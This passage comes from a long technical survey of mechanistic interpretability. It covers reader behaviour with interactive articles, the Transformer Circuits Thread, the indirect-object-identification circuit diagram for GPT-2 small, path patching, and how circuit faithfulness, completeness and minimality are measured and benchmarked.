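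The most detailed evidence here on what readers do comes from Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web*. They published three articles, promoted them on social media and logged each visitor's scrolling, time on the page and use of the interactive features. Conlen's dissertation gives the full results:

| Article | Sessions | Median time on desktop | Median time on mobile | Desktop readers who reached the end |
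|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics* (musical rhythm) | 10,000 | 86 seconds | 20 seconds | 73% |
| *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | 7,055 | 116 seconds | 40 seconds | 76% |
| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | 55,193 | 78 seconds | 41 seconds | 45% |

Readers used features that were central to an article far more than optional ones. On desktop computers, 85% of the visitors to *Beat Basics* played the rhythms, and the median visitor to the guitar article plucked a string 22 times. Only 14% of the guitar article's visitors played the example of beat frequencies, a more advanced way of tuning, and 2% adjusted it.

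The article on dimensionality reduction, a set of methods for drawing data with many variables on a flat page, is the closest to a circuits paper. It ended with buttons that revealed how three algorithms work. Of the desktop readers who reached the end, 41% clicked none of the buttons and so missed part of the article. About 15% of all desktop readers clicked a button and then examined the graphic it changed. A slider let readers alter one of the drawings, but the median reader never touched it. About 5% alternated between moving the slider and inspecting individual data points, as they would have to do to understand its effect.

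Checking a circuit also requires a reader to change something, such as a cut-off, and look closely at what happens. If readers of circuits articles behaved like the visitors in the study, most would accept the published selection without testing it. They might not, because those visitors came from sites such as Twitter and Reddit and typically stayed for under two minutes, whereas a researcher may spend an afternoon on one paper. The articles studied also date from around 2018. The study had no static versions for comparison, so it can't show whether interaction improved understanding.

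Before the study, the New York Times had reported that only a fraction of its readers interact with graphics and had suggested that designers move away from interactivity. Conlen objects that designers turned this into a rule of thumb and may now choose worse presentations because of it. A more useful rule, based on his data, is that readers will use a feature that carries the main point but may never see a detail that appears only after a click. A circuits article that follows this rule would put important caveats, such as the extra routes to the dog-head detectors, in the main text or the figure.

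### The Transformer Circuits Thread

In December 2021 some of the same researchers, by then at the AI company Anthropic, started a successor for language models, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. According to the thread, they would previously have submitted to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, they followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had published projects such as *World Models*, each on its own website. The Distill editors had recommended this approach.

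The first batch included the paper by Elhage and colleagues, a set of exercises, video talks and descriptions of the team's software, including a tool for making interactive diagrams. The focus of later papers moved from whole attention heads to learned features. The 2025 attribution-graph papers came with graphs that readers can browse.

The Transformer Circuits Thread publishes work at very different stages of completion. Its *Transformer Circuit Videos* warns viewers that errors are very possible, and the polished paper superseded the first couple of talks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the April issue, repeats the request and explains that some items are minor points the team is unlikely ever to turn into a paper.

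Informal notes give researchers somewhere to report failures. In one note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a team describes trying to understand small networks that read handwritten digits. Once a network had a hidden layer, its neurons seemed inscrutable, and the team eventually switched to language models. Such a note can save others from repeating the attempt, and it corrects the impression of steady success that published circuits give. However, these notes appear on the same website as finished papers, so someone who follows a citation to a single result may miss the warning at the top that the work is informal.

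Anthropic also continued to invite outside comments. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) ends with remarks and replications by researchers at other organisations. Other replications are published separately, such as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, on the company's own website. It rebuilds the kind of replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues used and tests the method on a task in which the model must choose a greater number, because earlier researchers had already worked out part of the mechanism. Goodfire's best replacement model had 79 active features on average and a token accuracy of 59%, which the company considers consistent with the original results.

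Distill was a neutral venue for authors from several institutions, and its editors could reject a submission. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where the work moved, mainly presents research by Anthropic, which owns it and decides what appears there and whose comments to invite. Outsiders can see less of informal feedback from colleagues than of peer review, so independent replications are more important. The informal feedback may well be better, though, and the Distill editors themselves doubted that peer review catches many errors.

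### Printed copies, archives and services that close

A printed copy of an interactive article shows only one state of each figure. Conlen's dissertation includes a chapter that first appeared as a web article, and nine of its twenty figures have captions that explain what readers could do in the interactive version. One of these figures plays a different bird's song for each point on a chart in the web version, but the printed version shows only the points.

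Conlen's software adds still images of every relevant state to the static version of an interactive article. That is practical for an article with 22 settings. But InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, so a printed explorer with one page per neuron would need about 10,000 pages. Anyone making a static version must again choose what to leave out, and readers can no longer see what was omitted.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper on attention heads that continue repeated sequences, appeared as a web article in March and as a PDF on the preprint server arXiv in September. The PDF is easier to store and cite, and it will probably still open in twenty years. The web page depends on scripts that future browsers may not run.

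A text-only copy loses even more information. In *Visualizing Weights*, the figure that breaks down the high-frequency factor identifies its input neurons only by their pictures, so a reader without the images sees five coefficients but doesn't know what they multiply.

Web archives can store a page's scripts as well as its text, so the figures may still work in the archived copy. A figure fails if it requests data that the archive didn't copy or needs the original server to calculate something. Explorers on separate sites, such as Microscope or Neuronpedia, which hosts features and attribution graphs, are therefore particularly vulnerable. If one closes, readers can still see the simple figures in an article that links to it, but they lose the evidence they would need to check them.

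Discussions can disappear in the same way. *Visualizing Weights* thanks three participants in the Slack channel by name for their early comments, but the comments themselves are on Slack rather than in the article.

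## The schematic diagram of the indirect object identification circuit

The main diagram in Wang and colleagues' conference paper is a static drawing of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Its boxes, arrows and labels summarise many experiments, which the rest of the paper describes.

### The task and the three-step algorithm

The drawing uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object (IO), meaning the person who receives something. John is the subject (S), and the researchers call the two occurrences of his name S1 and S2. The word after S1, "went", is S1+1. The final "to", where the model makes its prediction, is END.

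Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names, all one token long. Either name can come first, so the model can't succeed by always choosing the first one. They measured its performance by the logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S})$$

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences. But the right name received only 49% of the probability on average, and the logit difference doesn't measure how much went to tokens other than the two names. The circuit therefore explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

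The paper gives a short algorithm that would be enough to do the task:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

### Lines, boxes and arrows

The words of the sentence are on the left of the drawing. Each one feeds a line that represents the residual stream at its position. Boxes represent classes of attention heads. A head moves information from one line to another, so arrows connect each box to the lines it reads from and the lines it writes to.

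The kinds of arrow correspond to vectors inside an attention head. A head working at position $i$ computes a query $q_i$ from its own position, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each position $j$ that it could read. Apart from a scaling constant, its attention pattern is

$$A_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\,(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

where the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Roughly speaking, the query represents what the head is looking for, the keys represent what each position has to offer, and the values are what the head copies.

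Key and value arrows start at the line a head reads from, and output arrows end at the line it writes to. The caption groups query arrows with output arrows because a head's query comes from the line it writes to. This can confuse newcomers, since the query is an input to the head.

An arrow into a later head's query or keys means that an earlier head affects where the later head attends, while an arrow into its values means that the earlier head affects what it copies. The most important connection in this circuit runs through a query.

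### Seven classes of heads on one sentence

Researchers number heads by layer and position within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. The appendix of the paper assigns every head in the circuit to a class:

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Mainly reads from | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 (second "John") | S1 (first "John") | Where the earlier copy of the token was |
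| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 ("went") | S1 | Information about the preceding token |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | A signal that S is a repeat, and where S1 was |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END (final "to") | S2 | A signal that steers the Name Movers away from S |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO ("Mary") | A copy of the name, which raises its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | The opposite of a copy, which lowers the logit |
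| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies from head to head | Copies of names, mainly after damage to the Name Movers |

The first step is to detect that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first and output its position. On long sequences of random tokens, two of these heads, 0.1 and 3.0, were among the three heads that attended most strongly to earlier copies of the current token, so they seem to detect any repeated token, not only names.

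The same information also travels by a longer route. At "went", the Previous Token Heads copy information about "John" from the position before. At the second "John", the Induction Heads attend to "went" because it followed the earlier "John". Their output marks the second "John" as a repeat and indicates the position of the first.

The S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the last word of the sentence, "to", where on average 0.51 of their attention goes to the second "John". Their output enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads and makes the first "John" a worse match for those queries. Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the signal with one from a sentence with unrelated names. The Name Mover Heads then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

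The Name Mover Heads produce the answer by copying what they attend to, and on average they give 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. To test the copying separately, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

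Two classes of heads in the diagram don't fit the simple account of the circuit. Negative Name Movers attend to the names as the Name Movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that these heads help the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Backup Name Movers do little copying in the intact model, and their role becomes visible only when other heads are knocked out. When the researchers knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They guess that the model learned this from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

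### Path patching, backwards from the output

To justify an arrow from one class of heads to another, the researchers had to measure one head's direct effect on another. Replacing a head's output throughout the model would not isolate that effect, because every later component could react to the change. They therefore introduced path patching, which replaces the output only along chosen paths. The replacement comes from running the model on a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats in this sentence, so it has no obvious answer.

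Testing whether head 8.6 affects the query of head 9.9 works like this:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save what every component computes.
2. Run it on the original sentence again with every head's output frozen, except that 8.6 gets the output it had on the second sentence.
3. Record the query that 9.9 would now compute. Only the change to 8.6 can have altered it.
4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded query into 9.9 and let all later components respond normally.
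5. Compare the logit difference with that of an ordinary run, and average over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

A large drop means that the path carries information the model needs.

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits at END. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so they called these heads Name Movers. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so they called these Negative Name Movers. Next they looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries and found the four S-Inhibition Heads. They then found four heads that affect the S-Inhibition Heads' values. Two of these, the Duplicate Token Heads, attend from S2 to S1, and the other two, the Induction Heads, attend from S2 to S1+1. Finally, they looked for heads that affect the Induction Heads' keys and found the Previous Token Heads.

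"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies the Backup Name Movers by knocking out the Name Movers and repeating the search for heads that affect the logits. It keeps the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not belong to another class, a choice it describes as arbitrary.

The order of the search matters when reading the diagram, because a missing arrow can mean that nobody looked for a connection. For instance, the researchers didn't trace what feeds the Name Movers' keys, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its position to hold much information about the task.

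#### Twenty-six heads, or 28

The searches described so far produce 23 heads. A search in an appendix for heads that affect the S-Inhibition Heads' keys adds three more (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). The total of 26 matches the list in Wang and colleagues' paper, but their abstract on the conference website still gives the number as 28.

The circuit's apparent size depends on what one counts. It includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position. With about 16 tokens in a sentence, there are around 2,300 such pairs, and the circuit includes 26 of them. The 1.1% figure is fair, since each head in the circuit counts at a single position, but it partly reflects the length of the sentence.

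### What the drawing leaves out

The diagram omits the MLP layers. Path patching freezes the other attention heads but lets the MLP layers recompute their output, so an arrow marking a "direct" path between two heads can include several MLP layers, which may transform the information on the way. The first MLP layer is also essential, since knocking it out alone makes the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The diagram also omits layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, and "Interpretability in the Wild" states that their effect isn't understood.

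In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda discusses the paper with three of its authors and lists the role of MLPs among the open questions. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the paper, remarks on the same page that GPT-Neo, another model of the same size, does the task through a composition of MLPs. A diagram showing only attention heads would omit most of that model's mechanism.

#### Two signals on one arrow

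The arrow from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries represents two signals. The token signal contains the subject's name and reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal contains the position of the first "John" and reduces their attention to that position, whatever word is there.

To separate the signals, the researchers ran the model on altered sentences and inserted the resulting S-Inhibition output into the original run. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps John as the subject but moves his first mention to where Mary was. In the original sentence, its token signal still warns against John, but its position signal now warns against Mary's place. The average logit differences across all combinations were:

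| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model prefers the subject. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits the table with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

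Each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

The signals also seem to have different origins. Altering the position information in the output of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads lowered the logit difference almost as much as altering the S-Inhibition Heads directly, while altering only the names had little effect. The token signal presumably comes from the second "John" itself, which the S-Inhibition Heads can read directly. The exact content of the position signal is still unclear. Lengthening the start of the sentences didn't change the result, which suggests that the signal gives the distance between the two mentions, not an absolute position.

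#### Mixed company in a box

The heads in the Backup Name Mover box vary more than those in any other box. Four behave much like Name Movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 prefers the first "John" and copies it, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. A reader who took the box's name as a description would expect all eight heads to do the same thing. This error probably doesn't affect the reader's overall understanding of the circuit, since these heads matter least individually and changing exactly which ones are included hardly affects the circuit's performance.

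The three heads from the appendix are weaker examples of their classes. The researchers call head 0.10 a fuzzy Duplicate Token Head, because it spreads some attention over the words between the two mentions, and it didn't stand out on random tokens. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are fuzzy Induction Heads. Head 5.8's attention to S1+1 is below 0.1, although only the token at the start of the text gets more.

The fuzzy heads act on the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, whereas the clearer members of their classes act mainly on the values. The diagram can't show this difference because key and value arrows are a single kind in its caption. It also doesn't show that heads 0.1 and 3.0 appeared to have opposite effects through the keys and the values.

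The "Induction Heads" box takes its name from earlier work, in which an induction head helps a model continue a repeated sequence. On a second "John", such a head would raise the logit of "went". In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a positional signal pointing to the first "John". The name is justified because heads 5.5 and 6.9 behave like ordinary induction heads on random repeated sequences, but a reader who knows the earlier work could easily misread the box. "Interpretability in the Wild" did not investigate how the heads produce the positional signal.

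#### The sentences the model gets wrong

The diagram describes how GPT-2 small finds the right name, but the model sometimes picks the wrong one. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the 26-head circuit usually gives the right answer in these cases. They then searched for components missing from the circuit and traced two ways these change the answer.

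In one example, computation omitted from the circuit changes the queries of the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". In another, the omitted computation changes the keys, the route that Wang and colleagues had not traced. A Name Mover then retrieves "Katie" less and a Negative Name Mover retrieves it more, which both favour the wrong answer, "Vanessa".

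Zhang and colleagues had to add 63 head-position pairs to the circuit to raise the share of reproduced errors on new sentences from 14% to 75%. The model was wrong on 225 of those 26,000 sentences, so a diagram that also covered its errors would be more than three times as large to explain less than 1% of the cases. Leaving the errors out makes sense for a diagram of how the model does the task, but it makes the diagram less useful to a reader who wants to know why the model fails.

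### The algorithm and the diagram compared

According to Wang and colleagues, the three major classes (Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads) correspond to the three steps of the algorithm, but the match is loose. Step 1 collects all the names, whereas the Duplicate Token Heads only detect that one token has occurred before, which doesn't involve "Mary". Step 2 removes "John" from a list, but in the model both mentions of "John" remain available and the Name Movers give them less attention.

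Unlike the algorithm, the diagram shows where and in what order each step happens. The model detects the repeated name at the second "John" and later uses that information at "to". The diagram also shows redundant parts, including two routes that detect the repeat and a group of heads that can replace the Name Movers. The Negative Name Movers appear only in the diagram, because a step that lowers the score of the right answer would make no sense in the algorithm.

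But the algorithm makes the circuit's purpose clear. A reader who had only the diagram's arrows could work out that information flows from S1 to S2 to END, but might not guess that this serves to eliminate the repeated name. The algorithm also applies to sentences the diagram doesn't cover. If both names occur twice, step 3 has no name left to output, so the model should struggle. The researchers used this reasoning to construct sentences that often mislead GPT-2 small. On those sentences, the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", a connection missing from the diagram.

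The same three-step algorithm could describe GPT-Neo, which uses a different mechanism, so knowing that a model follows the algorithm reveals little about its parts. The algorithm also suggests that the model rules out John by name, but the model relies mostly on his position. The diagram doesn't show this difference either, because it uses one arrow for both the name and position signals.

### How later papers changed the conventions

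#### MLP layers as boxes

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, extended path patching to MLP layers. Their task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number greater than 32. Path patching needs a second sentence, which they made by replacing the last two digits of the start year with "01". The last four MLP layers were among the components that contributed most to the output, so they drew these layers as nodes. Seven attention heads in the main circuit bring the start year to these layers.

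Adding MLP layers made the search more complicated. MLP 10 affects the output both directly and through MLP 11, so the researchers had to patch both routes at once to test which heads feed MLP 10. It also made the boxes in the diagram coarser. MLP 10 is drawn as one box but contains 3,072 neurons. No single neuron can compute "greater than", although the ten most important produce a rough version together.

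Hanna and colleagues left the early part of the circuit, from the input words to the heads, out of their main figure because they considered the MLP layers the most interesting part. They put a fuller diagram in an appendix. A second diagram beside the main one shows which components received the real sentence and which received the "01" sentence when they tested the circuit, so readers can see what the experiment held fixed without searching the text.

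#### One box for each head

Another circuit from 2023 completes docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write for Python functions. The model is a transformer with four layers and no MLP layers, and it predicts the name of the next argument. The circuit has only eight heads, so the diagram can give each head its own box and arrange the boxes by layer and by the position where the heads write. Its arrows distinguish query, key and value connections. This layout suits the circuit because head 1.4 acts as an induction head at the final position and roughly as a previous-token head elsewhere, which a drawing that gave each head one class name would hide.

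#### Diagrams from an algorithm

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network as a graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces the value of each incoming connection, one at a time, with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold the researcher sets, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. A higher threshold gives a smaller graph. For the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and human researchers had already found all 68.

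Unlike the hand-drawn 2022 schematic, Conmy and colleagues' figure of the indirect object identification circuit shows individual components as nodes and makes the thickness of each line proportional to its importance. It does not show the three-step algorithm, and Conmy and colleagues leave researchers to work out what each node does after the search. Beside the circuit, they also show it in red within a graph of the full model, though that graph includes only connections between neighbouring layers.

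Automatic methods often lose the token positions as well. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that many of them treat a component as equally relevant at every position. In the two-name circuit, that would erase the difference between what happens at "went" and at the second "John". The paper's method scores connections separately by position. Since prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, it uses schemas, which mark the parts that play the same role in each prompt. Across two language models and three tasks, the resulting circuits balanced size and faithfulness better than circuits without positions.

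#### Hand-drawn circuits as answer keys

Researchers have also begun to treat the hand-drawn circuits as the correct answers when grading automatic methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) puts its predicted greater-than circuit, which has 29 heads, next to the "canonical" one that Hanna and colleagues found by hand. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses the S-Inhibition Heads as a test case. A fast method for estimating how important connections are missed some of these heads when limited to a small circuit, because each head has a low score on its own. The paper's hybrid method, which uses the fast one only for a generous first selection, kept all four heads.

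It is reasonable to test an automatic circuit-finding method by whether it recovers the S-Inhibition Heads, since there is good causal evidence for them. Agreement with the whole 2022 circuit is a less reliable test, because the choice of which borderline Backup Name Movers to include was arbitrary and the researchers did not trace every route. A method that disagrees with the diagram may therefore be right.

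Later summaries of the circuit simplify it further. The teaching summary in *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) lists six of the seven classes, omitting the Negative Name Movers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 appears to have recited from memory. The description names the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition Heads correctly but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. It also describes the S-Inhibition Heads as suppressing the subject's logit, when they actually lower the Name Movers' attention to the subject.

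## Testing whether a schematic matches the model

In the 2022 schematic, 26 attention heads are mainly responsible for how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads can do the task alone (faithfulness), whether the model also relies on other heads (completeness), and whether it needs all 26 (minimality). The circuit did well on faithfulness and minimality but failed the hardest version of the completeness test.

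### Running the circuit on its own

To run the circuit by itself, the researchers mean-ablated every other attention head, replacing its output with an average. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where those heads have no role in the explanation. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because the original sentences each repeat a name and their averages would have preserved that clue. They averaged each template separately, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

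With $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the full model and $C$ for the circuit, the faithfulness gap was

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = |3.56 - 3.10| = 0.46$$

The circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. Every MLP layer stayed active during the test, so this score measures the 26 heads and the MLP layers together, although the schematic shows only the heads.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, which they called naive. It leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and has only two Induction Heads and two Duplicate Token Heads among its 13 heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it is better than the full circuit, which has twice as many heads.

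This is probably because its omissions cancel out. Suppose a model's logit difference of 4 comes from a main part that adds 4, a helper that adds 1 and a suppressor that subtracts 1. An explanation that includes only the main part has a gap of 0. If researchers then find the suppressor and add it to their diagram, the total falls to 3 and the gap rises to 1, even though they now understand the model better. The Negative Name Movers are suppressors of this kind, so leaving them out of a circuit can offset the omission of other heads.

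### Two circuits joined by OR

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$. They run in parallel, and the model gives the right answer if either of them works (a logical OR). An explanation that includes only $C_1$ looks perfect until an experimenter starts removing things. With made-up logit differences, where a working model scores 3 and a broken one scores 0, the results are:

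| Removed | Full model | Explanation with only $C_1$ | Explanation with $C_1$ and $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All of $C_1$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When $C_1$ is gone, the model still works because of $C_2$, but the explanation with only $C_1$ has nothing left. The completeness criterion turns this into a general test. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

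$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with the heads in $K$ knocked out". If $K$ is empty, this is the faithfulness gap.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, too many to try. The researchers instead removed random sets, whole classes of heads such as all the Name Movers, and sets found by greedy search. The search adds one head at a time, each time choosing the one that seems most damaging from a random sample of heads.

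| Test | 26-head circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random sets and whole classes removed | Small gaps | Full model does much better than the circuit |
| Greedily chosen sets removed | Gaps up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

The middle row most strongly supports the larger diagram. For instance, when the Name Movers are removed, the Backup Name Movers can take over in the full model, and only the 26-head circuit includes these backup heads.

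The greedy result is bad for both circuits. A gap of 3.09 is almost as large as the model's entire logit difference of 3.56. One of the sets combines two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. The researchers could not explain what most of these sets had in common, so the test shows that something is missing but not what. A search for the worst case is a severe test, and failing it may not matter to someone who wants to know how the intact model usually works. But the schematic is not a reliable way to predict what happens when several parts of the model are damaged at once.

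### Whether every head matters

A circuit could pass both tests simply by including the whole model, so the researchers also checked that each head contributes. Removing one head at a time isn't enough. In the toy model, removing a single part of $C_1$ changes nothing because $C_2$ takes over, and the same is true of every other part. The minimality test therefore allows the experimenter to remove some other heads first. For each head $v$, there should be a set $K$ for which

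$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the toy model, removing $C_2$ first makes every part of $C_1$ essential.

All 26 heads had a score of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, but the scores varied widely:

| Head | Removed beforehand | Logit difference before | After removing the head | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (Negative Name Mover) | The other Negative Name Mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
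| 8.10 (S-Inhibition) | The other three S-Inhibition Heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.9 (Name Mover) | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 (Name Mover) | The other two Name Movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 (Backup Name Mover) | Name Movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

These values come from an appendix and start from a logit difference of 2.62 for the whole circuit, whereas the faithfulness result implies 3.10. Comparing them with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the earlier scores.

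Removing head 9.6 after the other two Name Movers raised the logit difference, so on this test the head made the circuit slightly worse at the task. It still passes because the formula uses only the size of the change. The 1% threshold is also hard to interpret because the researchers scored only heads inside the circuit. If an arbitrary head from elsewhere in the model could also reach 1% with a well-chosen $K$, there would be little reason to include the weakest Backup Name Movers in the diagram.

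Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation with misleading sentences in which both names occur twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The result supports the idea that the model detects repetition, but it gives little evidence about which heads do it.

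### How the score depends on the test

The 87% also depends on choices that the schematic doesn't show. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation test, including what to remove, what to put in its place and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then repeated the test of the two-name circuit with some of the choices changed:

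| Change to the 2022 test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit, not just heads | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use outputs from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was not statistically significant for connections |
| Ignore token positions when deciding what to keep | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when computing the replacement values | Higher |
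| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The last change can alter the score substantially. Suppose that on two sentences the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which would give 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Taking a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

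Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit's score varies widely from sentence to sentence. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model barely preferred either name. The circuit did better on sentences that mention the subject first. So it matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, perhaps including the one in the schematic.

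The replacement value can also change the score when the entire model is ablated. For another circuit, in a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, mean-ablating the entire model gave about 33% accuracy, as guessing would. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the inserted activity came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

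Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. They recommend zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation for isolating how it chooses between the names. This seems right, so a figure caption should state the ablation as well as the score.

#### What this means for the arrows

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by removing heads. This left every connection between the included heads in place, even those without an arrow in the diagram. For example, an Induction Head could still affect a Name Mover directly, without going through the S-Inhibition Heads. The 87% score therefore measures only the choice of heads, not the arrows drawn between them.

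When Miller and colleagues allowed information to flow only along the specified connections, the logit difference usually rose above the full model's. The excluded connections therefore seem, on balance, to work against the right answer. Path patching still gives good evidence that the arrows mark important routes, but not that these routes together reproduce the model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers who specify a circuit by its connections test it by ablating connections.

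### Attempts at a common standard

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a set of tasks and scores for comparing methods across several language models. They observe that metrics for circuits are "largely not standardized" and that researchers use faithfulness for two different goals. Some want to find the parts that help a model do a task, while others want every part that affects how it does the task, including parts that make it worse.

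The benchmark therefore has two scores. Both use the faithfulness ratio in which a perfect circuit gets 1, written here as $f$. The experimenter measures $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and plots a curve:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and 0 is best.

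The distinction matters for the Negative Name Movers. Leaving them out tends to raise CPR because the circuit then performs better, but it tends to worsen CMD if the circuit overshoots the model. Omissions that cancel out can still improve CMD at any single size, as they improved the naive circuit's faithfulness gap. Measuring ten sizes makes such a cancellation less likely to decide the result.

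Mueller and colleagues also fix the altered inputs that supply the replacement values, so that all methods are tested the same way. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen connections had a CMD of 0.75, and the best methods reached 0.02 to 0.03. Methods that select whole heads or layers did much worse, at 0.27 and 0.38. The benchmark counts a head as including all its outgoing connections, so circuits built this way can't be as sparse as circuits built from individual connections.

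A fixed test makes methods comparable, but it doesn't show which ablation is right. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests circuits with one chosen ablation and, as they expected, circuits found with that same ablation scored best. They also can't say what the best possible score would be for a real network, because nobody knows its true circuit. So they added a model trained to contain a known circuit for the two-name task, which lets them check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

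*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. The most effective additions combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable. The leaderboard remains open to new entries.

These scores all concern which parts belong in a circuit. They don't test the names on the diagram's boxes, so a circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score even if every name is wrong.

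### The Negative Name Movers and copy suppression

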